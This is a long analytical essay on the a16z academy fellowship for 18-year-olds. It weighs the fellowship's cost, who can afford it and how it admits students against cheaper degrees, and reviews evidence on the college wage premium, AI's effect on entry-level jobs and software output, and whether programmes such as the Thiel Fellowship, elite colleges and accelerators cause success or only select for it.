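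A year at the academy would help mainly with employers who know a16z. Glynn quotes Kevin Haynes of *Inc.*, who thinks students could leave with something more valuable than a degree, "an inside track to Silicon Valley". That may well be true for someone who stays there, but the year would help much less with a hospital in Ohio or a ministry in Seoul, or if technology companies cut back their hiring. An app that impressed investors in 2028 may also look trivial by 2033, when anyone can produce a better one in a minute, but someone with a degree from 2028 will still meet the entry requirements for medical school. Deming raised a related worry in Axios's *Tech's new pitch for college* (2026), that companies have an interest in training people for their own needs.

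Biyani wants graduates to have a choice between founding a company and joining one, but both options are in technology. His better reply is that the fellowship doesn't rule out a degree. Someone who spends a year there at 18 and then starts a four-year course will graduate at 23, a year later than their friends. Someone who does the two-year programme first would have no credits to transfer, so they would graduate at 24, after paying elite prices for the first two years.

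### Who can afford to go

The day after the launch, the Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) described the first class in *a16z is challenging Silicon Valley's love for drop-outs by launching a school* as 50 students "wealthy enough to pay elite-level tuition" who want an inside track to connections and jobs. But the founding class will pay no tuition, as Biyani wrote in the launch post and CBS News confirmed. Downes seems to have applied the later programme's price to the first class.

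Much of the objection still holds after the correction. Students must find and pay for their own rooms in one of the most expensive cities in the United States. The $50,000 in compute credits can't be spent on rent, and the co-ops, which may bring in wages, don't begin until June, after nine months of bills. A student from a poor family could put federal grants and loans towards rent and food at an accredited college, but would have to find that money elsewhere at the academy.

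Elite universities can be cheaper than a free fellowship for the poorest students. Since autumn 2025, Harvard has charged most families earning $100,000 or less nothing for tuition, housing or food. A gifted student from such a family could spend a year at Harvard at almost no cost but would have to pay a year's rent to attend the academy. A student from a rich family would save a year of full tuition by choosing the academy.

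Glynn expects that if the academy charges as much as an elite university from 2028, its places will go mostly to the children of America's wealthiest families, who will get an early route to important jobs in technology. He fears that this would help perpetuate an oligarchy. The outcome depends largely on financial aid. Elite universities have large endowments to pay for aid, but the academy has no comparable fund. Biyani told *Fortune*, "We will see over time how students will finance this." The academy still has time to devise a scheme, but Biyani's candid answer doesn't meet the objection.

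### Who has a portfolio at seventeen

Even if the academy paid everyone's rent, it would still choose people partly by what they had made before they turned eighteen. Some of the projects on The Horowitz Andreessen Academy's home page, such as the AI book indexer, need little beyond a laptop and free evenings, but teenagers who work after school or look after younger siblings have fewer free evenings. A six-jointed robot arm needs parts and somewhere to build it, and an enzyme company needs a laboratory, or at least adults who know how to get access to one.

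Research on university admissions gives some support to this worry. The economists Raj Chetty, David Deming (the same Deming) and John Friedman studied the Ivy League and four similar universities and found that children from the richest 1 percent of families were more than twice as likely to attend them as middle-class children with the same test scores. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Childhood and Education #21*, quotes their explanation that the gap comes from preference for the children of alumni, recruitment of athletes, and the weight given to non-academic credentials. None of these three factors was associated with greater success after college, whereas test scores predicted it well. According to a summary that Mowshowitz also quotes, admitting students on test scores alone would cut the richest 1 percent's share of places from 15.8 percent to 9.9 percent.

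A portfolio is a non-academic credential, so the academy could easily favour the rich in the same way. The other half of the finding applies less well to the academy. Many of the activities that impress university admissions officers have no users or customers, and a product that strangers pay for might predict success much better than the presidency of a school club. AI also makes many projects cheaper. Palmer reported that Horowitz said on the firm's podcast, "Now everyone has an opportunity to create a breakthrough," though this is closer to the truth for software than for projects involving enzymes.

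If the academy gives real weight to test scores and its reasoning tests, a student with high scores and one modest project should be able to compete with a student who had a workshop at home. But Biyani has said that proof of work will come before grades, and the academy hasn't explained how it will weigh test scores against a portfolio. Publishing the family incomes of the first class would show outsiders how the admissions method had worked.

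### The case for cheaper degrees

Many critics of the academy also want college to change. After Andreessen and Horowitz spent six hours of podcast on higher education in 2024, the education reformers Horn and Tavenner recorded a response, *Is College Worth It?* They welcomed the attention but disagreed with parts of the diagnosis, and Tavenner argued for "third-way solutions" that avoid taking sides for or against college. Glynn hopes that, if the academy's experiment works, publicly funded schools of the same kind will open to all students on merit.

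The United States already has cheap colleges. A year at a public community college cost about $3,860 in 2023 before financial aid, according to College Board figures reported in Quartz, and students can usually transfer their credits to a university. Sam Altman, whose picture is on the academy's home page, has invested in Campus, a company that runs a two-year college. Campus hires lecturers who also teach at universities such as Stanford and Howard, gives every student a coach, and offers associate degrees in subjects such as business administration. It says 68 percent of its full-time, first-time students graduate. A student at such a college could build a company in the afternoons, though they would have to find their own mentors.

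The most direct contrast with the academy is a degree that Sal Khan announced in April 2026. Khan founded Khan Academy, which offers free online lessons. His new Khan TED Institute is a joint venture with TED, which produces the TED talks, and ETS, which runs standardised tests. Fore (2026) reported in *This CEO has teamed up with Google, Microsoft, and McKinsey* that the institute will begin with a bachelor's degree in applied AI for under $10,000. Stanford charges $67,731 for a year's tuition, and a student who paid a similar price for a year at the academy could have paid for six of Khan's degrees instead.

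Khan largely agrees with Biyani that the world is changing too fast for the usual degree, and he is asking companies which skills they value. Google and Replit are partners in both his institute and the academy. Students at the institute will advance when they show that they have mastered the material, however long that takes, and will work in teams on applied AI projects. But Khan wants to reach people whom traditional universities shut out, as well as workers who already have a degree and need new skills. Unlike the academy, his institute will offer a credential and have no campus.

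Giving up the campus has drawbacks. Much of the coursework will be online, for students to do in their own time, and Torenberg's remark that "content is not coaching" applies well to it. Khan has already had a similar disappointment with Khanmigo, an AI tutor he launched three years before the announcement. He has since admitted that it was "a non-event" for many students, who "just didn't use it much". Amit Sevak, who runs ETS, says the degree will be different because students will tutor one another, hold discussions and work in structured teams. He also argues that many professional relationships now form among colleagues who work far apart. That seems true of many jobs, but video calls seem less likely to give an eighteen-year-old the friendships that Torenberg and Deming have in mind.

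The institute is not yet open as an accredited college. At the announcement, Khan said that it would seek accreditation and that he expected it to open within 12 to 24 months, between April 2027 and April 2028. American accreditors normally want to see a new college in operation before they fully approve it, so the first students may have to start before they know whether their degree will be recognised. They would risk less than $10,000 and could probably stay at home and keep a job. The academy's first students will pay no tuition, but they must move to San Francisco for a year, and the fellowship won't lead to a degree.

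## Whether a degree still pays as AI changes entry-level work

Sal Khan wants to make a degree cheaper, while the academy asks its students to postpone or skip one. Which response to AI is better depends partly on what a degree is now worth. The academy's pitch assumes that degrees are losing value and that skill at building things is gaining it, but either could be true without the other.

### The wage premium and the return on a degree

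College graduates still earn far more on average than people with only a high school education, a gap economists call the college wage premium. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2025 that a typical graduate earned almost $32,000 a year more, according to a summary by AAU, an association of leading research universities. Liberty Street Economics (2025), the bank's research blog, put the return on a degree at 12.5 percent.

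That figure treats college as an investment. A student pays tuition and gives up about $150,000 in wages over four years, then earns extra every year until retirement. A savings account would have to pay 12.5 percent interest a year to do as well. But the estimate is for a typical graduate who finishes on time, and it leaves out the cost of living on campus. Students who take five or six years, or who get no financial aid at an expensive college, earn a lower return, according to Liberty Street Economics' *When College Might Not Be Worth It* (2025). The bank's economists concluded that a degree might not be worth it for at least a quarter of graduates. The estimate may also overstate what college itself does, because graduates might have earned more than other workers even without a degree.

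The college wage premium has recently started to fall, by at least one measure. Using the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey, the economists José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín found that the premium, measured in log wages, fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). This means graduates earned about 87 percent more than non-graduates in 2022 and about 78 percent more in 2026.

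The three economists link about 28 percent of the drop to AI. They scored occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do, and found that wages grew more slowly after 2022 in the more exposed ones. By 2026, going from no exposure to full exposure was associated with an estimated wage loss of about 8 percent. Graduates' jobs are more exposed on average, so graduates lose more. Multiplying the wage loss by the difference in average exposure accounts for about 0.014 of the 0.051 drop. The economists describe the pattern as noncausal. Tyler Cowen, who posted the abstract and whom the academy lists among its teachers, doesn't think AI is driving the change.

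The New York Fed study described the premium as close to its all-time high, but the newer figures show it falling. They are probably the better guide to its direction because they run to 2026. Even so, college still looks like a good investment. Graduates' percentage advantage in pay shrank by about a tenth between 2022 and 2026. If the extra earnings in the New York Fed's calculation shrank in the same proportion, the return on a degree would fall by roughly one percentage point, to a little over 11 percent.

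The premium also stopped growing long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *What happened to the college wage premium?* (McKay, 2025), a Minneapolis Fed article, reports that the premium rose strongly in the 1980s and 1990s, then stagnated as employers' demand for graduates slowed relative to their demand for other workers. Attributing the recent fall to AI therefore requires explaining why it differs from the slowdown already under way.

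### Why the premium can hold while new graduates struggle

The figures for people just out of college are much worse. In the third quarter of 2026, 5.2 percent of recent graduates were unemployed, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a news report on the New York Fed's latest update. The bank defines recent graduates as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Their unemployment rate was the lowest in more than a year, but still above the 3.6 percent recorded in March 2019.

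From 1990 to 2018, young graduates' unemployment rate exceeded the rate for all workers in only eight months, according to UA.News' *42% of recent US graduates work in jobs not requiring a degree*, a summary of *Fortune*'s reporting. Their rate has been higher every month since January 2021. In June 2026, it was 5.7 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for all workers.

Many of those who do find work take jobs that don't usually require a degree, which the New York Fed calls underemployment. The rate rose slightly to 42.5 percent in the third quarter. This is less unusual than the unemployment figures, since underemployment reached 43.4 percent in October 2020 and about a third of graduates of all ages are underemployed. Underemployment also doesn't always mean bad work. Some graduates get experience in such a job and then move to one that uses their degree.

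A large wage premium can coexist with all this because it is an average over whole careers. Someone who works from 22 to 65 spends about a seventh of that time in the New York Fed's "recent graduate" group. If that group's pay fell by 10 percent and older graduates' pay stayed the same, the average for all graduates would fall by less than 1.5 percent. Unemployed graduates don't lower the average, because they have no wages. The premium also depends on the pay of people without degrees, so it can stay large when both groups do badly.

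The gap also widens with age. In *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a paper on AI and the returns to schooling and experience, Deming, the Harvard dean, followed American workers to age 60 and found that the premium rose from 27 percent at age 25 to 60 percent at 55. He calculated the premium differently from Azar and his co-authors, so the levels don't match. Graduates tend to enter professional jobs, where each year of practice raises pay more than it does elsewhere. A degree therefore leads to a better starting salary and, more importantly, to work that people get better at for decades.

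The best reason to worry about these averages is that the 55-year-olds in them started work in the 1980s and 1990s, when companies hired juniors to do routine work and the juniors learned the rest of the job by doing it. If AI takes over the routine work and companies stop hiring juniors, today's graduates may never reach the years in which a degree pays most. This would show up only slowly in the wage premium, so studies of young workers' jobs are more useful to someone deciding now whether to go to college.

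### What payroll records show about young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a Stanford study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, is the best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment among young people. They used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then tracked employment in each by age group, starting before ChatGPT's release.

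Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. By July 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 percent below its late-2022 peak. Young workers in less exposed occupations, such as nursing aides, did much better. After adjusting for changes at each company, the economists found a relative decline of 13 percent in employment for young workers in the most exposed jobs. A November 2025 revision, which used more months of data, raised the estimate to 16 percent.

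The adjustment makes the study stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison. If a bank loses money and halves its hiring, its young programmers and young receptionists both suffer, and comparing the two groups removes the shared loss. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and did not appear where they mostly use it to help them learn or check their work. A general downturn wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

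But comparing jobs within a company can't control for a shock that hits one occupation at every company. Technology companies hired huge numbers of programmers in 2020 and 2021, when interest rates were near zero, and stopped as rates rose. When hiring stops, would-be recruits lose out, since companies mostly keep their existing staff. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found similar results when they left out technology firms and computing jobs, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

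*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) used unemployment insurance records and found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Something other than generative AI must have started that rise, though AI may have prolonged it. The decline in young people's jobs has continued. A later Stanford analysis found 4.8 percent fewer early-career jobs in AI-exposed fields than a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Debatable*.

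The same article reports a study by Ramp, a company that manages business spending, which seems to show the opposite. Companies that adopted AI grew their workforces by 10.2 percent over the next two years, and their entry-level employment by even more. This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because companies already expanding are more likely to buy new tools. But the study does show that companies can adopt AI and still hire beginners.

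### Studies that found little or no effect

Danish data provide a cleaner test in one respect, because they show who actually used AI. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and journalists, and matched the answers to government records of pay and hours. They compared how earnings changed for workers who took up chatbots and for those who didn't. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than about 1 percent.

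The Danish result is convincing for chatbots in 2023 and 2024. Users reported saving only about 3 percent of their working time, which would give employers little reason to change their staffing. But the result is weak evidence about programmers in 2026, who hand whole tasks to AI agents. It also averages over workers of all ages, so it could miss a change confined to new hires.

More recent American data show no jump in graduate unemployment either. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined June, July and August 2026, which they argued could be the first summer when enough workplaces used AI for its effect on new graduates to show. Unemployment among these graduates didn't rise significantly compared with earlier summers, or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees, two groups that should be less vulnerable.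 Including people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader measure didn't increase in summer 2026 either.

Their finding and the Stanford one can both be right, because the Stanford study measures jobs in particular occupations, while Fairlie and Wu measure whether graduates have any job. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer and now manages a coffee shop isn't in the payroll count of young programmers, but isn't unemployed either. AI could be closing some careers to beginners without leaving them out of work, and the high underemployment rate is consistent with that. A household survey also reaches relatively few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a moderate rise in unemployment.

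Other economists think remote work is a bigger cause. New York Fed researchers found that it accounts for 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic, according to CBS News' *This is the main reason some college grads are struggling* (2026). Natalia Emanuel, an economist at the bank, argues that managers find it hard to train beginners remotely, so they prefer people who already know the job. Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose only from an average of 3.1 percent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 percent in 2022–2025, so remote work would explain about 0.4 percentage points. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that graduates in jobs suited to remote work did worse in 2026.

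The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate, because a job that someone can do on a laptop at home is often one that AI can help with. If Emanuel is right that companies avoid beginners because training them remotely is difficult, this matters for the academy, because a young person who lives in San Francisco and can come to the office every day would have an advantage, with or without a degree.

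The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, blames a general lack of hiring. EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that employers in all industries are hiring fewer people and that workers are staying in their jobs. This hurts new graduates everywhere because they don't already have jobs. The information sector, often described as one of the first to lose jobs to AI, employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates, so even severe losses there couldn't explain much of the national rate.

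AI may also be reducing pay before it reduces jobs. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) found that wages in occupations near the top of the AI exposure scale fell 4.9 percent relative to those near the bottom, with no detectable change in employment. Starting wages fell 10.76 percent on the same comparison. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, however, found fewer jobs for young people but little change in pay. The two teams used different data and mostly different age groups, but their disagreement is still a reason not to rely too heavily on either result.

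### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published a report on office careers. It estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if it had stayed on its earlier path (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers attribute the gap to people who never got hired rather than to layoffs.

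To get this figure, the researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend to the present, which gives about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, compared with an actual number of about 31.9 million. The result assumes that growth would have continued at the old rate, which nobody can check. The researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy pandemic hiring may explain part of the gap.

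The fall in actual employment is harder to dismiss. White-collar jobs have declined by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. An economy-wide slump would have hurt both. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reported that output in the main white-collar industries kept growing even as their employment shrank. AI could be the reason, but companies that overhired in 2021 could also have let the extra staff go without losing output.

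The report's evidence on beginners is more modest than its headline figure. Their prospects have worsened in industries that use AI widely, where the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the whole economy, the share hardly changed. If a fifth of an industry's postings were normally for beginners, an 8 percent fall would reduce their share to a little over 18 percent.

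By late 2026, AI had probably reduced openings for beginners in a few occupations, above all in software, but the evidence that it had hurt the prospects of graduates in general was weak. This should not reassure the founders, because most of their students will want to work in software. According to UA.News, unemployment in 2024 census data was 7 percent among recent computer science graduates and 7.8 percent among computer engineering graduates, compared with 2.1 percent among nurses. Academy students who look for programming jobs in 2028 will compete with those graduates.

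### What AI does to software output

The founders could reply that their students will be able to build far more than a junior programmer could a few years ago. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI raises programmers' output at a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within twelve months. The measure was the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a programmer submits for others to check before it becomes part of the product.

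The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect the whole company and lasting differences between people. Early adopters were already far more productive before they had the tools, so simply comparing AI users with everyone else would have been misleading.

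The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by only about 12 percent at first, then kept growing with practice and doubled after about nine months of using AI. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The extra pull requests were larger than before, and the share that the company later had to reverse did not rise. With stricter controls for events in each month, the gain was 50 percent instead of 100, so the exact effect is uncertain. The company paid for unlimited AI tools and encouraged people to experiment, and the researchers regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

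Two details are encouraging for the academy. The gain came mostly from sustained use, and the academy gives every student $50,000 in compute credits and a year to spend them. The gain was also larger in newer code and barely present in the company's oldest programs, and students will mostly be writing new code. But juniors gained about as much as seniors, so AI didn't help them catch up. University students can also practise with the same tools by subscribing to them.

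Once the company had made code easier to write, reviewing it became the bottleneck. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved them without comment while automated tools did more of the checking.

The bottleneck seems to extend to finished products. In a second study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers attribute the gap to the human work that follows the coding. AI helps most at the beginning of a project, and people still have to test the result, agree on it and decide to release it. The researchers expect better AI to remove some of these bottlenecks, and the tools have already improved since He and colleagues' data ended in April 2026.

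These results can support either side. For the founders, they confirm that one person can now make much more, and that the hard parts left are choosing a product, finishing it and finding customers. The academy plans to teach those skills through Pursuits and courses such as The Craft of Selling. Each student could try several ideas in a year and abandon the bad ones, which would have been impractical when every attempt took six months.

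Critics read the same numbers as a sign that skill at building may be worth less than the founders think. A skill pays well when it is useful and few people have it. If AI lets millions more people write software, employers and customers will pay less for that ability alone, much as degrees lose value when more people hold them. Critics see the flat downloads as a warning, because having more apps doesn't give people more time to use them. Checking AI's work also takes knowledge that a computer science course may teach more thoroughly than a year of fast projects.

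In jobs exposed to AI, employers increasingly want judgement, communication and leadership from beginners, the consulting firm PwC told Fortune (2026). People have usually developed these abilities later in their careers. NPower (2026), a charity that trains people for technology jobs, found with the Burning Glass Institute that employers want early-career staff who already have two or three years' experience. An academy student will have one year of projects and about three months in a co-op, which is more than many graduates can offer but less than these employers want.

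The critics are probably right that the ability to build software is becoming less scarce, but this is a better argument against a coding course than against the academy. The academy's value depends on whether it can teach judgement and help students find customers, which studies of how fast programmers work don't measure.

### What an 18-year-old should make of this in 2027

Nationally, a degree still gives young people an advantage in finding a first job, but the advantage has shrunk. In early 2026, 5.7 percent of recent graduates were unemployed, compared with 7.2 percent of people of similar age without a four-year degree, according to JBizNews' *College Grads Face Unemployment Above National Rate for Fifth Straight Year*. That gap is unusually small by historical standards.

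In New York City, young graduates briefly had a higher unemployment rate than non-graduates their age. HK01, a Hong Kong news site, reported from the city comptroller's figures that in March 2026 the rate was 7.3 percent for graduates aged 22 to 27 and 7.1 percent for non-graduates, the first time since at least 2011 that graduates had done worse. By September, graduates were doing better again, with a twelve-month average of 7.3 percent across the wider metropolitan area, compared with 8.1 percent for non-graduates.

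Skipping college doesn't protect people from AI's effects on work, because AI also threatens the routes by which workers without degrees have moved into better jobs. More than 15 million of these workers are in occupations highly exposed to AI, according to *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (Heck, Muro and colleagues, 2026). Nearly 11 million of them hold what the researchers call gateway jobs, such as clerical work and customer service, where people have traditionally built the skills for better-paid work. Almost half of the usual moves from gateway jobs to higher-paying ones are also highly exposed.

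The academy's students won't be typical of graduates or non-graduates. Someone who has sold software to strangers at 17 has better prospects than the average non-graduate, and could probably get into a college whose graduates do better than average. National figures can't establish which path is better for that person, but they do show that never getting a degree would mean giving up an advantage that is modest at 25 and large at 55, along with the chance to enter professions outside software.

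Someone who leaves school in 2027 and takes a four-year degree, with or without a year at the academy first, will graduate in 2031 or 2032. Nobody knows what entry-level work will look like by then, since studies reach different conclusions even about 2026. That uncertainty is a reason to prefer choices that are easy to reverse. The fellowship is easy to reverse for a student who can afford the rent and has a college place to return to. A student who has to give up a college place or a generous aid offer to attend is taking a much bigger risk, and should want better evidence than a weak job market for graduates.

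## Whether such programmes make people succeed or pick those who would anyway

Better evidence would have to separate the academy's effect on its students from the effect of selecting people who would have succeeded anyway. Caplan predicts that "50 handpicked people" will do well, but he attributes this to how they were selected.

The first class's results could provide only weak evidence of whether the academy helps its students succeed. Suppose each of the 50 students would have a 10 percent chance, without the academy, of founding a company that raises money from investors within five years. If the academy had no effect, five students would still succeed on average. By chance alone, eight or more would succeed about 12 percent of the time, and two or fewer about 11 percent of the time.

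If the academy doubled each student's chance of success from 10 to 20 percent, a class of fifty would average ten successes, but about one class in five would still have seven or fewer. If the academy announces in 2032 that eight of its first fifty students founded funded companies, that result will be about as consistent with a school that has no effect as with one that doubles its students' chances.

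Luck would probably matter even more than this, because the calculation assumes that students succeed or fail independently. The academy's founders hope that classmates will start companies together, in which case three co-founders would share the same company's success or failure.

More classes would reduce the role of luck, but the 10 percent chance of succeeding without the academy would still be a guess. For a teenager who already has paying customers, the chance might be 30 percent. After ten classes, an outsider could measure the academy's success rate quite precisely but would have nothing to compare it with. Raising money is also an awkward measure of success here, since a16z could invest in the students' companies itself.

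### Fifteen years of the Thiel Fellowship

The closest precedent, the Thiel Fellowship, has never solved this problem. The investor Peter Thiel founded it in 2011 to pay young people to skip or leave college and spend two years on their own projects. The first 24 fellows, all under 20, got $100,000 each, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Peter Thiel gives $100,000 each for 24 youths to skip college*. The grant rose to $200,000 for the class the Thiel Foundation (2025) announced in May 2025, and is now $250,000. Unlike compute credits, it can also cover living expenses such as rent. The fellowship has no campus or set courses, but it introduces fellows to investors, scientists and one another.

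The Thiel Foundation says its class of 2026 has twelve fellows, and that more than 300 came before them. Earlier fellows include founders of Anthropic, the design-software company Figma, the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Cognition, which makes an AI programmer called Devin. Fortune (2025) valued the businesses that came out of the programme at more than $100 billion, and the foundation now puts the figure at hundreds of billions, most of which must come from a handful of companies.

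The investors Aaron Brown and Richard Dewey made the best case for the fellowship in a 2023 column in the Sun Journal. They counted 11 founders of "unicorns", private companies worth at least $1 billion, among the first 271 fellows. That is about 4 percent, a very high rate for any group of teenagers. They argued that the Rhodes scholarships and all similar awards combined couldn't match it, and concluded that colleges probably block or delay their most promising students.

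Their comparison is weak because Rhodes scholars applied to study at Oxford, while Thiel fellows applied to leave college and build something. The two groups would differ in how many companies they founded even if neither programme had any effect. Valuations can also collapse. Luminar, a sensor maker the column uses as an example, was once worth $8.5 billion and filed for bankruptcy in December 2025.

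Selection could explain the 4 percent more easily than it first appears. The fellowship had about 6,000 applications in one year, according to Newsweek (2017). Eleven unicorn founders among 271 fellows is about one per class of 25. For selection to explain all of it, one applicant in 6,000 would have to be heading for a billion-dollar company anyway, and the foundation would have to include that person among the 25 it chose. That would take real skill, which venture capitalists claim to have.

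The best-known fellows differ in how much the fellowship could have done for them. Dylan Field left Brown University in 2012 to take the grant and used it to start Figma, so the fellowship may well have changed the course of his life. Vitalik Buterin had already published the plan for Ethereum when he became a fellow in 2014. Chris Olah, a fellow in 2012, helped found Anthropic in 2021, but his earlier jobs at Google and OpenAI probably contributed more to that than the grant did.

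More recent classes make the fellowship look even better at finding founders who are already on their way. *Thiel Foundation Reveals 2024 Class Of Thiel Fellows* (Chowdhry, 2024) lists 20 people, seven of whom were already building Cognition, the AI hiring company Mercor or the chip designer Etched. Cognition had shown Devin to the public about two weeks before the announcement, and had raised $21 million in a round led by Founders Fund, Thiel's venture firm. All three companies have since become unicorns. The early fellows were unusual dropouts too. One of them, Andrew Hsu, had earned three science degrees by 16, according to *Raise a Glass* (Locke, 2015).

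The fellowship could still help such people by naming them as fellows. *Permission to Think For Yourself* (Martins, 2026) describes how selection became an accomplishment as the programme's prestige grew, perhaps making it the sort of credential Thiel had set out to oppose. An investor may agree to meet an unknown nineteen-year-old because Thiel's staff chose them. *Here's What Happened When Peter Thiel Tried to Kill College* (Harthorne, 2016) summarises an investigation that found Thiel had hoped to fund breakthroughs on the scale of the moon landing and had created an exclusive network for entrepreneurs who were already successful. Such a network can be valuable to its members, but less of the credit for their success would then belong to the two years away from college.

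Few fellows seem to have regretted leaving college. Of the first 83, six went back and two quit the programme, according to Higher Ed Dive, and Locke counted ten back on campus by June 2015. The foundation doesn't seem to publish a current figure. Eight of nine early fellows interviewed by the *Chronicle of Higher Education* thought they had learned more about themselves and about business than they would have in college, but they couldn't know this because none of them had spent those two years in college.

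No published study appears to compare fellows with similar people who missed out, although the foundation had the material for one from the start. Martins reports that Danielle Strachman, who ran the programme in its early years, had a binder on each of 40 finalists for the first class. Twenty-four became fellows, leaving 16 whom the foundation had examined closely and nearly chosen. If it had followed the runners-up from every class, it might now have a few hundred people to compare with the 300 fellows. People involved in the programme still disagree about how to judge it.

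### What elite colleges do for the people they admit

Economists who study elite colleges face the same problem, but have far more people to study. Graduates of selective colleges earn more than other graduates, but these colleges admit students who would probably have earned more anyway. *Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College* (Dale and Krueger, 2002) compared students who had got into similar sets of colleges. For example, two students might both get into Yale and a less famous university, but only one goes to Yale. Dale and Krueger found that students who attended the more selective college later earned about the same as those who didn't, except that students from low-income families earned more.

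A variant of the method uses applications as a measure of ambition. On his blog, Bet On It, Caplan set out the results for students who started college in 1989. Attending a college whose students scored 100 points higher on the SAT, the main American admissions test, was associated with 5.6 percent higher earnings. After Dale and Krueger controlled for where else students had applied, the figure fell to minus 0.8 percent. Applying to colleges with scores 100 points higher was associated with 9.9 percent higher earnings, whichever college the student attended. The academy should expect something similar, because a teenager willing to put their work in front of a16z and move to San Francisco probably has the drive to do well anywhere.

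Dale and Krueger got much the same result when they repeated their study with official earnings records. But their original study covered only people in full-time work. When the economists Suqin Ge, Elliott Isaac and Miller included everyone in the same survey, they found that 100 extra points went with 14 percent higher earnings for women, partly because these women worked more. They still found no effect for men.

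The method's weakness is that students choose which offer to accept, and their reasons may affect their later careers. Someone may turn down Yale, for example, because of a scholarship or a research group they want to join elsewhere. Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders*, avoided this problem by studying people on waiting lists, where the college makes the last decision. The study, cited earlier on who gets into the Ivy League and four similar universities, also compares those twelve with leading public universities.

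Comparing waitlisted people who got in with those who didn't shows a college's effect only if its choices had little to do with how promising the applicants were, as when it needs a cellist for the orchestra. To check this, the economists looked at other elite colleges' decisions on the same applicants. If a college had been taking the strongest people from its waiting list, the others should have admitted those people more often too. Chetty and colleagues reported no such pattern in the 2023 version of the paper, so the people admitted and the people turned away seem to have been about equally promising.

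Attending one of the twelve colleges instead of an average flagship public university raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1 percent of earners by 50 percent. It also nearly doubled their chance of going to an elite graduate school and almost tripled their chance of working at a prestigious firm. The effect on average earnings was small, as Dale and Krueger had found. According to Marginal Revolution's *David J. Deming now has a Substack* (2023), this is because students at good public universities also do very well, typically ending up between the 80th and 90th percentiles of income. If 10 in every 100 students would have reached the top 1 percent from a public university and 15 do so from an elite one, the other 85 or so may notice no difference.

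The study partly supports the academy's case, because it shows that an institution can make a rare outcome, such as reaching the top 1 percent, more common among people who are already exceptional. Founding a large company is also a rare outcome. The study can't separate the possible reasons for the effect, which include teaching, contacts and the name on the degree. The academy hopes to offer teaching, contacts and a respected name, but no degree.

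The same result counts against permanently giving up a place at Stanford to attend the academy. The student would lose a boost that has been tested, and no one has tested whether the academy provides one.

### What accelerators add, and which parts work

Accelerators, of which Y Combinator is the best known, resemble the academy more than colleges do. They take in a group of very young companies for a few months, give them advice and usually some money, and introduce them to investors. They also keep lists of applicants they nearly accepted, and researchers have made good use of these lists.

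Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee published the most useful of these studies in 2018. It covers Start-Up Chile, a government programme that gave each company about $40,000 and a place to work, without taking shares. Judges scored the applicants, and roughly the top hundred in each round got in. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee compared companies just above the cut with companies just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. A company ranked 98th is hardly better than one ranked 103rd, so a large difference between the two groups afterwards would probably come from the programme.

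They found no sign that the money and office space helped. Some participants then competed for a place in a smaller scheme within the programme, which added a mentor, regular meetings to report on progress, and introductions to experts and investors. Companies just above the cutoff for this scheme went on to raise about three times as much capital and employ about twice as many people as those just below it.

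If the same holds in San Francisco, the $50,000 in compute credits and the building will matter less than the weekly progress reviews and the coaches. Torenberg describes the academy's goal as finding "the right mentors, the correct bottlenecks, and the right introductions" for each student, which is close to what worked in Chile. But only about 60 companies went through the smaller scheme, so the true effect could be well below the estimate. Their founders were also older than the academy's students and already had a company to discuss with a mentor, while a student still looking for an idea needs a different kind of help.

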